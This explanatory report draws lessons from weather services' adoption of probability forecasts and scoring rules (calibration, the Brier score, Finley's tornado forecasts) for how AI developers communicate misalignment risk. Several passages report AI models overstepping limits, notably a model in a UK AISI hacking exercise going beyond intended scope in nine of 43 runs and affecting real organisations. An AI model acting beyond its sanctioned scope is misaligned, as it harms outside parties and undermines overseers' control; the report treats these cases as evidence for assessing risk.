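# What weather forecasting's shift to probabilities implies for telling policymakers about AI risk

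## What a probability forecast says

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its own models. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is roughly the case of a model acting against its makers' intentions, as "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that this was up from "very low". A weather service that thinks rain is possible, by contrast, publishes a number, such as a 30% chance of rain. Specialists make both statements for people who have to act before they know the outcome. But the rain forecast ties its number to a defined event, so anyone with a rain gauge can check over time whether the numbers are accurate.

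Weather services once published mainly flat statements such as "rain tomorrow". The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. This report looks to meteorology because, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), a review for statisticians, it was the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had checked in detail.

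### Who reports on AI risk, and who reads the reports

Developers are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A current example of a frontier model is the one presented in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is sold under two names with different safeguards. Developers assess their own models and publish the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version explains that the company issues a system card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. Evaluators are outside bodies that test models or check a developer's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests. METR, a nonprofit, both tests models and reviews reports, sometimes on narrow terms.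 Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Some officials receive these documents because of laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and others start reading them when something goes wrong. On 10 August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about three incidents in which, they said, Anthropic's models had hacked unsuspecting companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

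### Taking "30% chance of rain" apart

A categorical forecast is a prediction that an event will or will not happen, with no probability attached. "Rain tomorrow" is one, and by tomorrow night it is either right or wrong. A forecaster who is nearly sure of rain gives the same categorical forecast as one who only leans towards it, though a builder about to pour concrete might wait in the first case and go ahead in the second. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) found that most American public forecasts were still categorical, and that people had developed their own informal ways of guessing how uncertain the forecasts were. Rain forecasts, which gave a probability, were the main exception.

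A probability forecast gives a numerical chance that a defined event will happen in a defined place and period. The US National Weather Service, for example, defines the probability of precipitation (PoP) as the likelihood, in percent, of a measurable amount of precipitation at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. A 30% chance of rain this afternoon therefore means a 30% chance that a measurable amount will fall at any given point in the area during the afternoon.

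The event is at least 0.01 inch of liquid (about a quarter of a millimetre), or snow containing the same amount of water. According to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, that is usually enough for puddles to form. The threshold is arbitrary and excludes a few drops on a windscreen, but a gauge can show whether it was met.

The place is a point. The forecast covers a county, say, but the 30% applies to each spot in it: one garden, one gauge.

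A rain probability applies to the period named in the forecast. "This afternoon" runs from noon to six, and the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* gives a range of one to twelve hours for these periods. Without a period the number is nearly meaningless, because the chance of rain can grow as the period gets longer. If the chance is 30% for the afternoon and 30% for the evening, the chance of rain at some point in the two periods is between 30% and 60%. It is 30% if rain in the evening comes only after rain in the afternoon, 60% if it never rains in both, and 51% if the two are independent.

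The last part of the forecast is the probability. A 30% chance of rain is also a 70% chance of no rain, so a dry afternoon doesn't discredit the forecast.

Two readings of the number are wrong, and both turn up in surveys of the public. A 30% chance does not mean that rain will cover 30% of the area, and it does not mean that rain will fall for 30% of the time. The first mistake is easy to understand, because area does enter the calculation. In the Weather Service's account, the forecaster multiplies two quantities:

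PoP = (certainty that rain will form in or reach the area) × (share of the area the rain would cover)

Suppose a forecaster is 80% certain that showers will develop and expects them to cover half the county. The chance of rain at any one spot is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Now suppose a broad band of rain would soak the whole county if it arrived, and the forecaster is 40% certain that it will. The chance is 0.4 × 1, again 40%. The published figure equals the coverage expected if it rains only when the forecaster is certain of rain somewhere in the county.

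For a person with one garden, the chance of rain is the same on both days. But the chance of rain somewhere in the county is 80% on the day of showers and 40% on the day of the broad band, and that difference matters to an official responsible for every road there. The garden and county figures are probabilities of different events, and neither is more correct. A forecast is clear only if it clearly defines its event.

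Anthropic's rating is harder to break down in this way. The company describes the danger as a model taking actions which "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The event is therefore a change in the probability of another event, and no instrument would register it on the day. The date Anthropic gives, 15 July 2026, is the point up to which the report covers the company's models and actions, not a period during which the harm might occur.

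Weather forecasters also use verbal terms, but the National Weather Service has published a key that defines "slight chance" as 20% and "chance" as 30 to 50%. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 restates the August rating as "low rather than very low" and gives no percentage for either term.

### Base rates, calibration and reference classes

The base rate of an event, which meteorologists call climatology, is how often it happens in the long run. In a town where it rains on 110 days a year, the base rate of a rainy day is about 30%, so residents learn no more from a 30% forecast than from an almanac. In a desert town with ten rainy days a year, a 30% forecast is useful because it is about eleven times the usual chance.

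Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, someone collects all the days on which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain and counts how many were wet. If about 30 in 100 were, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Over 100 such days, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from about 21 to 39 wet ones by chance. A single day can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster good. Someone who announced 30% every day in the town with 110 rainy days would be well calibrated over the year but useless, so meteorologists score forecasts in ways that reveal this.

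In NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014), the meteorologist Jason Samenow explained that a 20% chance of rain means measurable rain in two of every ten "weather situations like it". Those situations are the forecast's reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and the estimate depends on which cases count as "like it". Suppose rain fell on 20% of past July days in a town, but on 60% of the July days when a front was approaching. If a front is approaching this 4 July, both figures are accurate, but the second is the better guide. Forecasters can narrow the class this way because they have decades of daily records, so enough days remain to count.

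A few cases of AI misbehaviour can also be counted. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a real internet connection switched on and the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That 21% is a sound frequency for that model in that set-up, but it isn't the chance that the model will misbehave in an accountant's office, where the tasks and safeguards are different. It may not even hold for the Institute's next test, because the Institute no longer leaves internet access on as standard. Anthropic faces the same choice of which cases to count as comparable in its August report, which cites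 the company's experience with earlier models as one argument that hidden misalignment is unlikely. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the new models resemble the old ones.

### Probability, severity and confidence

People discussing risk tend to confuse three quantities. Probability is how likely the event is. Severity is how bad it would be. Confidence is how solid the forecaster thinks the estimate is, and how much it might change with new evidence.

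A rain probability doesn't measure how much rain will fall. It is the chance of at least 0.01 inch, so a 90% chance of drizzle can look more serious than a 20% chance of a cloudburst. A householder deciding whether to put sandbags at the door also needs to know the likely amount.

Risk analysts often combine probability and severity into a single figure, expected harm, by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, though a government might prepare for them very differently. Anthropic's August rating is about a quantity of this sort. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the company's definition of risk as "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the report claim by claim in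 *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the way Anthropic breaks it down for each type of misalignment:

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that goes unmitigated)

The product can be "low" because the probability is small, the harm is limited or the safeguards are good, and an official would want to know which. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts anyone can measure its terms.

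Confidence, the least familiar of the three, depends on how much evidence is behind an estimate. Suppose one coin has come up heads half the time over thousands of tosses, and nothing is known about the bias of another. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the well-tested coin should barely move, because thousands of earlier tosses support it. For the unknown coin, if every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of another head is now 11/12, or about 92%.

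Forecasters have sometimes published probabilities in a form that hides this difference. The US Climate Prediction Center issues seasonal outlooks that sort temperature and rainfall into three classes (below, near and above normal), each with a base rate of one third. Where none of its methods has shown any skill, it marks the map "EC", for "equal chances". The same label could also mean that the forecasters believe the three outcomes are equally likely, as the National Research Council pointed out, so a farmer looking at the map can't tell which is meant.

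Evaluators of AI models have sometimes stated a risk separately from their confidence in the estimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis, and that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

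The August 2026 rating mixes them. Anthropic explained afterwards that it had moved from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty, following disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and that it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Doubt about an argument can legitimately raise a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor's argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Incidents then leave a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the original figure even though the argument is still 90% likely to be sound. Anthropic's estimate of the risk may have risen in this way, or it may have stayed the same and the company chose the higher rating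 as a margin of caution. A congressional staffer who has only the word "low" cannot tell which happened.

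## How weather services adopted probability forecasts, 1906 to today

In 1871 Cleveland Abbe, a meteorologist with the US Signal Service, which then ran the national weather service, began issuing bulletins called "Weather Synopses and Probabilities". They described the weather he thought probable but gave no numerical probabilities. Glahn (2013) notes in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting* that observations were scarce at the time, and a forecaster without long local records has no base rate to start from.

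William Ernest Cooke became Western Australia's government astronomer in 1896, and the job included the weather. Storms reached Perth from an ocean on which he had no stations, and he later admitted that he had faced the prospect of daily forecasts with "fear and trembling". According to Hutchison's *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer* (1980), he visited nearly all the existing weather stations, drilled the observers, replaced poor instruments and started daily forecasts for Perth, the goldfields and the whole colony. In 1906 he proposed that forecasters attach a graded weight to each prediction to show how much confidence it deserved.

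Historians long thought Cooke's work was the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasting, but Murphy (1998) showed in *The early history of probability forecasts* that a few forecasters had quoted odds and probabilities in the eighteenth century. Cooke may well have been the first head of a public weather service to think the public should be told about his doubts.

A weight ranks forecasts by confidence. To turn it into a probability, somebody has to work out how often forecasts of that weight come true, which requires forecasts definite enough to check. Cooke reckoned that about 90% of his forecasts were totally correct, 8 or 9% partly correct and 1 or 2% wrong. Hutchison points out that these figures are hard to interpret, because a vague forecast for a large region is easy to get right.

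Cleve Hallenbeck had headed the Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, since 1915, according to Adobe Gallery's *Cleve Hallenbeck, et. al*. In 1917 he published a study of the area's rain, *Summer types of rainfall in upper Pecos Valley*, and by 1920 his office was giving the valley rain forecasts in percentages. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, thinks Hallenbeck's account of them may be the first description of a probability forecast in the modern sense. The forecasts required local knowledge, a rain gauge and a forecaster willing to commit to a figure. Other offices had gauges too, but no one in the United States regularly offered the public rain percentages until 35 years later.

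### Trials in a few cities

One thing missing was an agreed way to score the forecasts. In a 1944 paper quoted by the blogger Lyons, Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau argued that probability statements would make forecasts more valuable and easier to check. In 1950 he published what is now called the Brier score. An office could then run a trial to test whether its forecasters did better than the historical base rate.

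Forecasters tried out probabilities one city at a time. At Salt Lake City, in the winter of 1949–50, they attached confidence factors to their rain and temperature forecasts. The Travelers Weather Service, a private company, began issuing the first regular public percentages at Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The Weather Bureau followed at Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). After four winters in San Francisco, Halbert Root concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful percentages up to two days ahead. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Frederick Sanders scored probability forecasts of many kinds of weather event made in the teaching laboratory, and found some skill up to three days ahead.

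The Philadelphia office left the fullest account of how such a trial worked. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, Stallard and the office's staff gave two reasons for wanting a trial. Forecasters too often predicted simply rain or no rain to avoid criticism, even when they couldn't tell which was coming. When they did hedge, their wording didn't help, because one forecaster used "chance" to mean 50% and another used it to mean less than 20%.

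From February 1963 to January 1965, the forecaster on duty in Philadelphia used judgement to estimate the chance of measurable precipitation at the airport four times a day. Each forecast gave a probability for each of the coming periods, most of them 12 hours long, normally in steps of 10 percentage points. For comparison, the office calculated base rates from the latest 20 years of records. The base rate for an ordinary 12-hour period was about 22.5%. The office did this work without a computer because machine time was too expensive for local studies.

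Stallard's group then proposed a scale for public use that became coarser further ahead, so that the office would publish only as much precision as its own record could support. For the first 24 hours, forecasters would use 5%, every multiple of 10 from 10% to 90%, and values at or near 0% and 100%. From 24 to 36 hours, they would stop at 80% and group everything higher together. From 36 to 48 hours, they would move in steps of 20 between 20% and 80%, because the trial had shown that the average forecaster couldn't tell 50% from 60% that far ahead.

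It also proposed checking forecasts against five or ten gauges instead of one, but that idea was less successful. Winkler and Murphy found in 1975 that observers generally still measured rain at a single official gauge in each forecast area.

### Six months of practice in private

On 10 June 1965 George Cressman, the director of the Weather Bureau, wrote to all his regional directors about forecast errors. He admitted that nobody knew how small the errors could be made, or how large an error the public would accept. In the meantime, he wrote, the Bureau should tell people how uncertain its forecasts were. He thought that published accuracy statistics would often baffle a layman, and that the most practical way to convey uncertainty was "the language of probability". He enclosed a phased plan for introducing probabilities in rain forecasts and asked for criticism. He warned that the public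 would first have to be "educated and indoctrinated", and that some forecasters would need brief training.

According to Glahn, the programme owed most to the perseverance of Charles Roberts, who headed the Bureau's Technical Procedures Branch. On 27 July 1965 Roberts circulated the draft of the letter that would formally start the programme.

Diemer (1966) reprinted the working papers of the Bureau's Western Region in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*, which show the forecasting routine almost hour by hour. Forecasters at six regional centres, including Seattle and Salt Lake City, already sent written guidance to nearby local offices. From October 1965, this guidance ended with a row of coded numbers giving the chance of measurable precipitation at the local office's gauge in each of five periods over the next 72 hours. The local forecaster read the guidance and then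 chose his own probability for each period. All the forecasters used the same list of values, which started with 0, 2, 5 and 10% and then rose in steps of 10 percentage points.

Staff entered the centre's figure, the local figure and the base rate side by side on a data sheet, and added the rainfall after the period ended. Each week they sent the sheets to regional headquarters in Salt Lake City, which scored them and returned the results monthly.

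The public did not see these forecasts, because the memorandum of 1 September 1965 barred stations from releasing them. The Bureau planned to study six months of data before deciding whether to issue probabilities to the public.

Twenty-six local stations took part at first. The region could not include every office because nobody had yet calculated all the base rates. Once headquarters had done so for the remaining towns with usable records, a second group of 16 stations joined for the first three months of 1966. Each of these stations calculated its own calibration at the end of every month. In the instructions' example, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on 40 occasions and sees rain on 24 of them, or 60%, has been too sure of rain. The stations plotted their results using pencil, red and green for the three periods, and mailed the graphs to Salt Lake City.

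By the spring Diemer judged that nearly all the stations had become proficient. He named five in the second group, including Walla Walla and Santa Maria, that still needed more training, and he could not judge two others because they had sent too little data. He also advised against a uniform rule on when a local office should stop making its own forecasts and use the centre's. Some offices could improve on the centre's guidance for only a day and a few for longer, so a single cut-off would have wasted the skill of the better ones.

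Histories date the national programme to 1965, when it began inside the Bureau. The Western Region kept its test forecasts internal until the end of March 1966, and *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973), a Weather Service memorandum, dates the system's implementation to that spring.

Once the Bureau published a percentage alongside the written forecast, it had to decide when the written part should mention rain. It settled on 30%, reasoning that forecasters should start mentioning rain when its chance was just above normal, which in the Eastern Region was about 20 to 25%. The rule was still in force in 1973, but it works badly in dry climates. According to the Western Region's instructions, a 20% forecast is five times the usual chance in a place where it rains in 4% of periods. Under a flat 30% rule, the written forecast there would not have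 mentioned rain.

### Letting the computer learn its own errors

The Bureau described its 1966 probabilities as mainly subjective. Producing them automatically required a computer model of the atmosphere, which starts from the current state of the air and calculates forward using the equations of physics. In June 1966 the National Meteorological Center, the Bureau's central forecasting office, put a six-layer model into service. The model was crude, with a lowest layer about 500 metres deep and results at 12-hour intervals. It could predict the broad pattern of pressure and wind, but not whether a gauge in Elko would collect a hundredth of an inch of precipitation.

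Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry closed the gap with a technique called Model Output Statistics. Dallavalle describes it in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. The first requirement is an archive: the model's past forecasts, stored alongside what the weather stations then recorded. Each past case gets a 1 if it rained and a 0 if it did not. A computer searches through the quantities that the model had predicted and picks the one that best accounts for the ones and zeros, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on until further additions hardly help. The result is an equation. With invented figures and only two ingredients, it might be:

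chance of rain = 0.05 + 0.35 (if the model predicts humid air) + 0.25 (if it predicts rising air)

The chance is 65% when the model predicts both and 5% when it predicts neither. The result can be read as a probability because, with wet days recorded as 1 and dry days as 0, the best-fitting single value for a group of similar days is their average, which is the share that were wet. The sum can come out below 0 or above 1, in which case forecasters set it to 0 or 1.

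An older method, "perfect prog", built its equations from observed weather and then fed in the model's predictions as though they were always right. Its probabilities for distant periods were therefore as extreme as those for the same afternoon. Glahn and Lowry's equations were fitted to the model's actual predictions, including its mistakes. If the model's two-day forecasts of humid air are often wrong, the equations give them little weight, and the percentage moves back towards the base rate. The Western Region had told its forecasters to make this adjustment by hand in 1965.

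The equations are specific to one model, so every improvement to the model makes them a little out of date. The developers also had so few cases to work with that they had to pool all the stations into one equation for rain. Sending out the results was difficult too, because the teletype lines were slow and the fax schedule was so full that adding a chart usually meant dropping an old one.

The first rain product of this kind covered the eastern states in February 1969. On 1 January 1972 a version for the whole mainland United States replaced the probabilities that forecasters at the national centre had been preparing by hand. Glahn gives much of the credit to Harlan Saylor, a senior manager there who was convinced that statistics should be used alongside physics. Local forecasters still issued the public forecast and could change the probability.

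### Canada asks for percentages

In Canada, broadcasters asked for rain probabilities. On 29 October 1981, a joint task force of the Radio Television News Directors' Association and the government's Atmospheric Environment Service made 13 recommendations for better weather information. The second was to include rain probabilities routinely because the public wanted them. The environment minister, John Roberts, accepted the recommendations the following spring.

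Zephyr's *Probability of Precipitation a reality* (1982) records what happened next. Al Campbell took charge in March 1982. David Grimes, a forecaster from the Pacific Weather Centre, joined him at the end of April and wrote a plan, a discussion paper and guidance for forecast offices. Each region then appointed a meteorologist to coordinate the change, recommend rain gauges for checking the forecasts, and report problems to Grimes. These meteorologists were also to propose studies of how often it rained in their region under different weather patterns, so the service was still working out some of its base rates.

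The service's information staff prepared a press kit with a fact sheet, a press release, a "Rough and Ready User's Guide" and taped radio announcements meant to be entertaining. The service began issuing the percentages on 5 July 1982. It planned to review the procedure that September and evaluate the programme in March 1983 before making the percentages permanent. They did become permanent, and CMOS Archives' *Probability of Precipitation (PoP) in Public Forecasts Announced* (2024) notes that they were still part of the public forecast 42 years later.

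The American Bureau tested its probability forecasts privately before publishing them. The Canadians started by publishing theirs, in 1982, and set dates for judging the results. This was less risky than it would have been in 1965, because by 1982 American forecasters had been publishing probabilities for 16 years.

### Many forecasts from slightly different starts

Model Output Statistics bases a forecast on one model run and what happened after similar runs in the past. Ensemble forecasting estimates the uncertainty of a particular day's weather more directly.

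Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. Measurements from weather stations, ships and satellites have gaps and small errors, and the errors grow as the model calculates forward. The forecasting centre therefore makes its best estimate of the present state, produces several dozen variants that differ from it by no more than the likely error, and runs the model from each. The runs stay close together for a long time when the weather is settled, but soon drift apart when it is not. The width of the spread shows how far ahead forecasters can trust the forecast. Counting the runs gives a first estimate of a probability. If 15 out of 50 bring rain to a town tomorrow afternoon, the estimated chance of rain is 30%.

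Wilks, rereading a famous 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Epstein, was surprised to find that it had already used an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from different starting points. Epstein had proposed a different, more mathematical way to follow uncertainty through a forecast, and he ran the ensemble only to check his answers. Ensembles then required far too much calculation for daily use. *Ensembles and probabilities in the 1980s*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), recounts how British researchers tried them in monthly forecasting during that decade. Routine use began in 1992 at ECMWF, which serves most of Europe's national weather services, and at the US national centre.

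The raw count isn't quite a probability, because the runs tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the real weather. All 50 may show rain on a day that stays dry. Two decades after ensemble forecasting began, Glahn found that the counts were still not reliable without statistical correction. The correction, like the equations of 1972, is based on comparing past runs with past weather.

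### Rain remains the exception

By the 1990s American forecasters had automatic guidance, ensembles and a tested public programme of probability forecasts for rain, but they had made little progress beyond rain. Sangster and Manker (1986), two Weather Service staff in Kansas City, had argued in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* that the newer models called for a more sophisticated way of passing information to users.

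The Weather Service eventually asked for outside advice, and in 2006 the National Research Council found that the service's own software was much of the obstacle. Local forecasters prepared public forecasts in a system that held one value for each weather element, such as a single temperature, for up to seven days ahead. Apart from the rain percentage, it could store almost no information about uncertainty. It also couldn't use the national centre's ensembles, which had begun 14 years earlier. Readers saw the same sort of figure for day seven as for the next day, which the council's committee called scientifically invalid and potentially misleading.

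The committee wanted the service to speed up work on a system that could turn ensembles, past error statistics and corrected model output into probabilities for most weather elements. A user could then look up the chance of a temperature below freezing or of wind above 26 knots. The committee also recommended that the forecasters' written discussions, one of the few places where they explained their doubts, appear in plain English. Two years later, the American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* (2008) stated the broader aim that every forecast would ideally include an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

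Other countries were slower to publish the chance of rain as a percentage. The UK Met Office, despite its early work on ensembles, added it to its public website only in 2011, and the BBC's weather site followed in 2018.

Most recently, weather services have begun using machine learning to produce their probabilities. A conventional ensemble needs a lot of computing because every run solves the physical equations for the whole globe. Machine-learning models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and once trained they need a small fraction of the computing. ECMWF put an ensemble of this kind into routine operation in July 2025, alongside its conventional one, and the US weather service did the same that December. ECMWF trains its model by scoring a whole group of runs against the weather that followed, in a way that penalises groups whose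 runs are too similar. For the American public, a 30% chance of rain means the same in 2026 as it did in 1966.

### What took longest

About 45 years passed between Hallenbeck's percentages of 1920 and the first national programme of 1965–66. Better computers don't explain why the delay ended, because forecasters in that programme set their figures by judgement, and automatic guidance for the whole country came six years later. The lack of a good way to score probability forecasts explains some of the delay, but Brier had supplied one by 1950. Epstein, writing in 1966, attributed the rest to doubts about how to use and interpret probabilities, among the public and "especially" among the meteorologists who had to issue the forecasts.

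Extending probability forecasts from rain to other weather has taken even longer and isn't finished. Glahn gives several reasons. The public never pressed for them, and many forecasters doubted that the public would understand them. They also take much more work, since describing the range of possible temperatures requires about ten times as many numbers as giving one. Forecasters can easily say "windy tomorrow afternoon", but somebody has to define "windy" before they can give it a probability.

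Glahn's most telling evidence comes from his own laboratory. After 1972, the laboratory sent local offices probabilities for other conditions, such as low cloud and poor visibility, together with yes-or-no forecasts derived from them. The probabilities were reliable, but forecasters made little use of them, and the laboratory dropped most of them for lack of demand. Glahn helped invent the method, so his account gives the supplier's view, but Canada's experience fits it. Broadcasters there asked for the probabilities, and the weather service had them on the air in a little over eight months.

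## How probability forecasts are scored

The score that Glenn Brier published in 1950 solved a problem that dated from 1884. In the spring of that year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and predicted, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each were favourable for tornadoes. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud clearly passed through the district during the forecast period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combined the results for all three months into one table:

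| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752, or 98.2%.

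Percent correct gives equal credit for every correct forecast. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of occasions, so nearly all of Finley's credit came from quiet periods that anyone could have predicted. The measure also counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed tornado, so a forecaster gets the highest score by predicting a tornado only when one is more likely than not, which is hardly ever. Yet Finley's warnings were very informative. A tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning (28%) as after a forecast of no tornado (0.85%).

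Within six months, three critics had proposed better measures, each with a perfect score of 1. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by luck, about 1.8 if Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, and gave him 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible part of the time and guesses at random the rest, and calculated that Finley's results matched those of one who was infallible 52.3% of the time. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle's measure gave 0.142. Doolittle later wrote that Finley's percentage was a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

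All three critics could reach such different results from the same four numbers because a categorical forecast leaves out how sure the forecaster was, and anyone scoring it must decide how many false alarms a hit is worth.

### Brier's solution

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was mainly worried that a badly designed score could lead a forecaster to predict something he does not expect. It is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do, so a forecaster may end up "playing the system". Brier found a score for probability forecasts that gives the forecaster no reason to do this.

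For each occasion, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the stated probability and square the result. The Brier score is the average:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong. Brier's original formula added the scores for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as modern ones. The US National Weather Service uses a slightly modified version that dates from 1963, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

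Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* but states *p*. On average he expects to score:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

He can't change the second term on the right, because it depends only on his belief. The first term is zero if he states what he believes and positive otherwise. With a 30% belief in rain, he expects a score of 0.21 if he states 30%, 0.25 if he states 50% and 0.30 if he states 0%. A score is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best score, on average, only by stating the probability they believe.

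It matters that Brier squared the gap between probability and outcome, because the unsquared gap is not a proper score, as Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. Under the unsquared score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%. To minimize the expected penalty, forecasters should state 0% for every belief below one half and 100% for every belief above it. A service that adopted this score would encourage its forecasters to go back to "rain" and "no rain".

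A proper score removes only the incentives to misreport probabilities that come from the score itself. Forecasters may also care about blame, and missing a disaster usually brings more of it than a false alarm. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* (Murphy, 1991) discusses overforecasting, or predicting events too often, as a problem with rare and severe events. Finley, for example, predicted almost twice as many tornadoes as occurred.

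### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.168 means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts, each of which measures something different. Take a forecaster who has issued rain probabilities for 100 days:

| Stated chance | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
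|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so the base rate is 40%. Murphy's split is:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated chance and the frequency that followed it. In this record rain fell exactly as often as the forecaster had stated at all three levels, so the gap is 0. (The term measures unreliability, in spite of its name, and a large value is bad.)

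Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency of rain at each forecast level and the base rate. The days at 10%, 50% and 80% contribute 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.4)², 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.4)² and 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4)², which add up to 0.072. A larger value is better because it means the forecaster has better separated days when rain was likely from days when it was not.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends on the weather, not the forecaster. It is highest when the event happens half the time, and close to zero for events that almost always or almost never happen.

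The score is therefore 0 − 0.072 + 0.24 = 0.168. Stating 40% every day would have given perfect reliability but no resolution, for a score of 0.24. Skill is the improvement over that simple forecast as a share of its score, which here is (0.24 − 0.168) / 0.24, or 30%.

Suppose a second forecaster sorts the days into the same three groups but exaggerates, stating 0%, 50% and 100%. The resolution is still 0.072, but the reliability term rises to 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.012, so the score worsens to 0.18 and the skill drops to 25%. Anyone with the forecaster's record can correct this by treating 0% as 10% and 100% as 80%, which returns the score to 0.168. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking forecasts, write that statistical correction can always restore reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. If a forecaster has put a likely day and an unlikely day in the same group,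 relabelling the group will not separate them.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a simple way to calculate reliability and resolution from the corrected forecasts. Reliability is the original forecasts' score minus the corrected forecasts' score, and resolution is the base-rate forecast's score minus the corrected forecasts' score. The same subtractions work with other scores.

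The split also shows the skill in Finley's forecasts. If they mean 100% and 0%, his Brier score is 0.0339, nearly twice as bad as the 0.0182 of someone who always states 0%. If a reader of his record had instead taken "tornado" to mean 28% and "no tornado" to mean 0.85%, the frequencies that actually followed, the score would be 0.0153, against 0.0179 for stating the base rate every time. That is a skill of 14.2%, which exactly matches Doolittle's 0.142 because, with only two kinds of forecast, his formula and the skill of the corrected probabilities are algebraically identical. The figure slightly overstates Finley's skill, since the reader would have needed the results to make the correction.

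### Skill compared with what?

Skill depends on the simple forecast chosen for comparison, and the base rate is often too easy to beat. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009 with a relative of the Brier score designed for quantities such as temperature. Compared with the long-run record, the forecasts had about 37% skill. But summers were getting warmer, and an equally simple forecast based on the previous summer did better than the long-run record. Compared with the previous-summer forecast, they had only about 23% skill.

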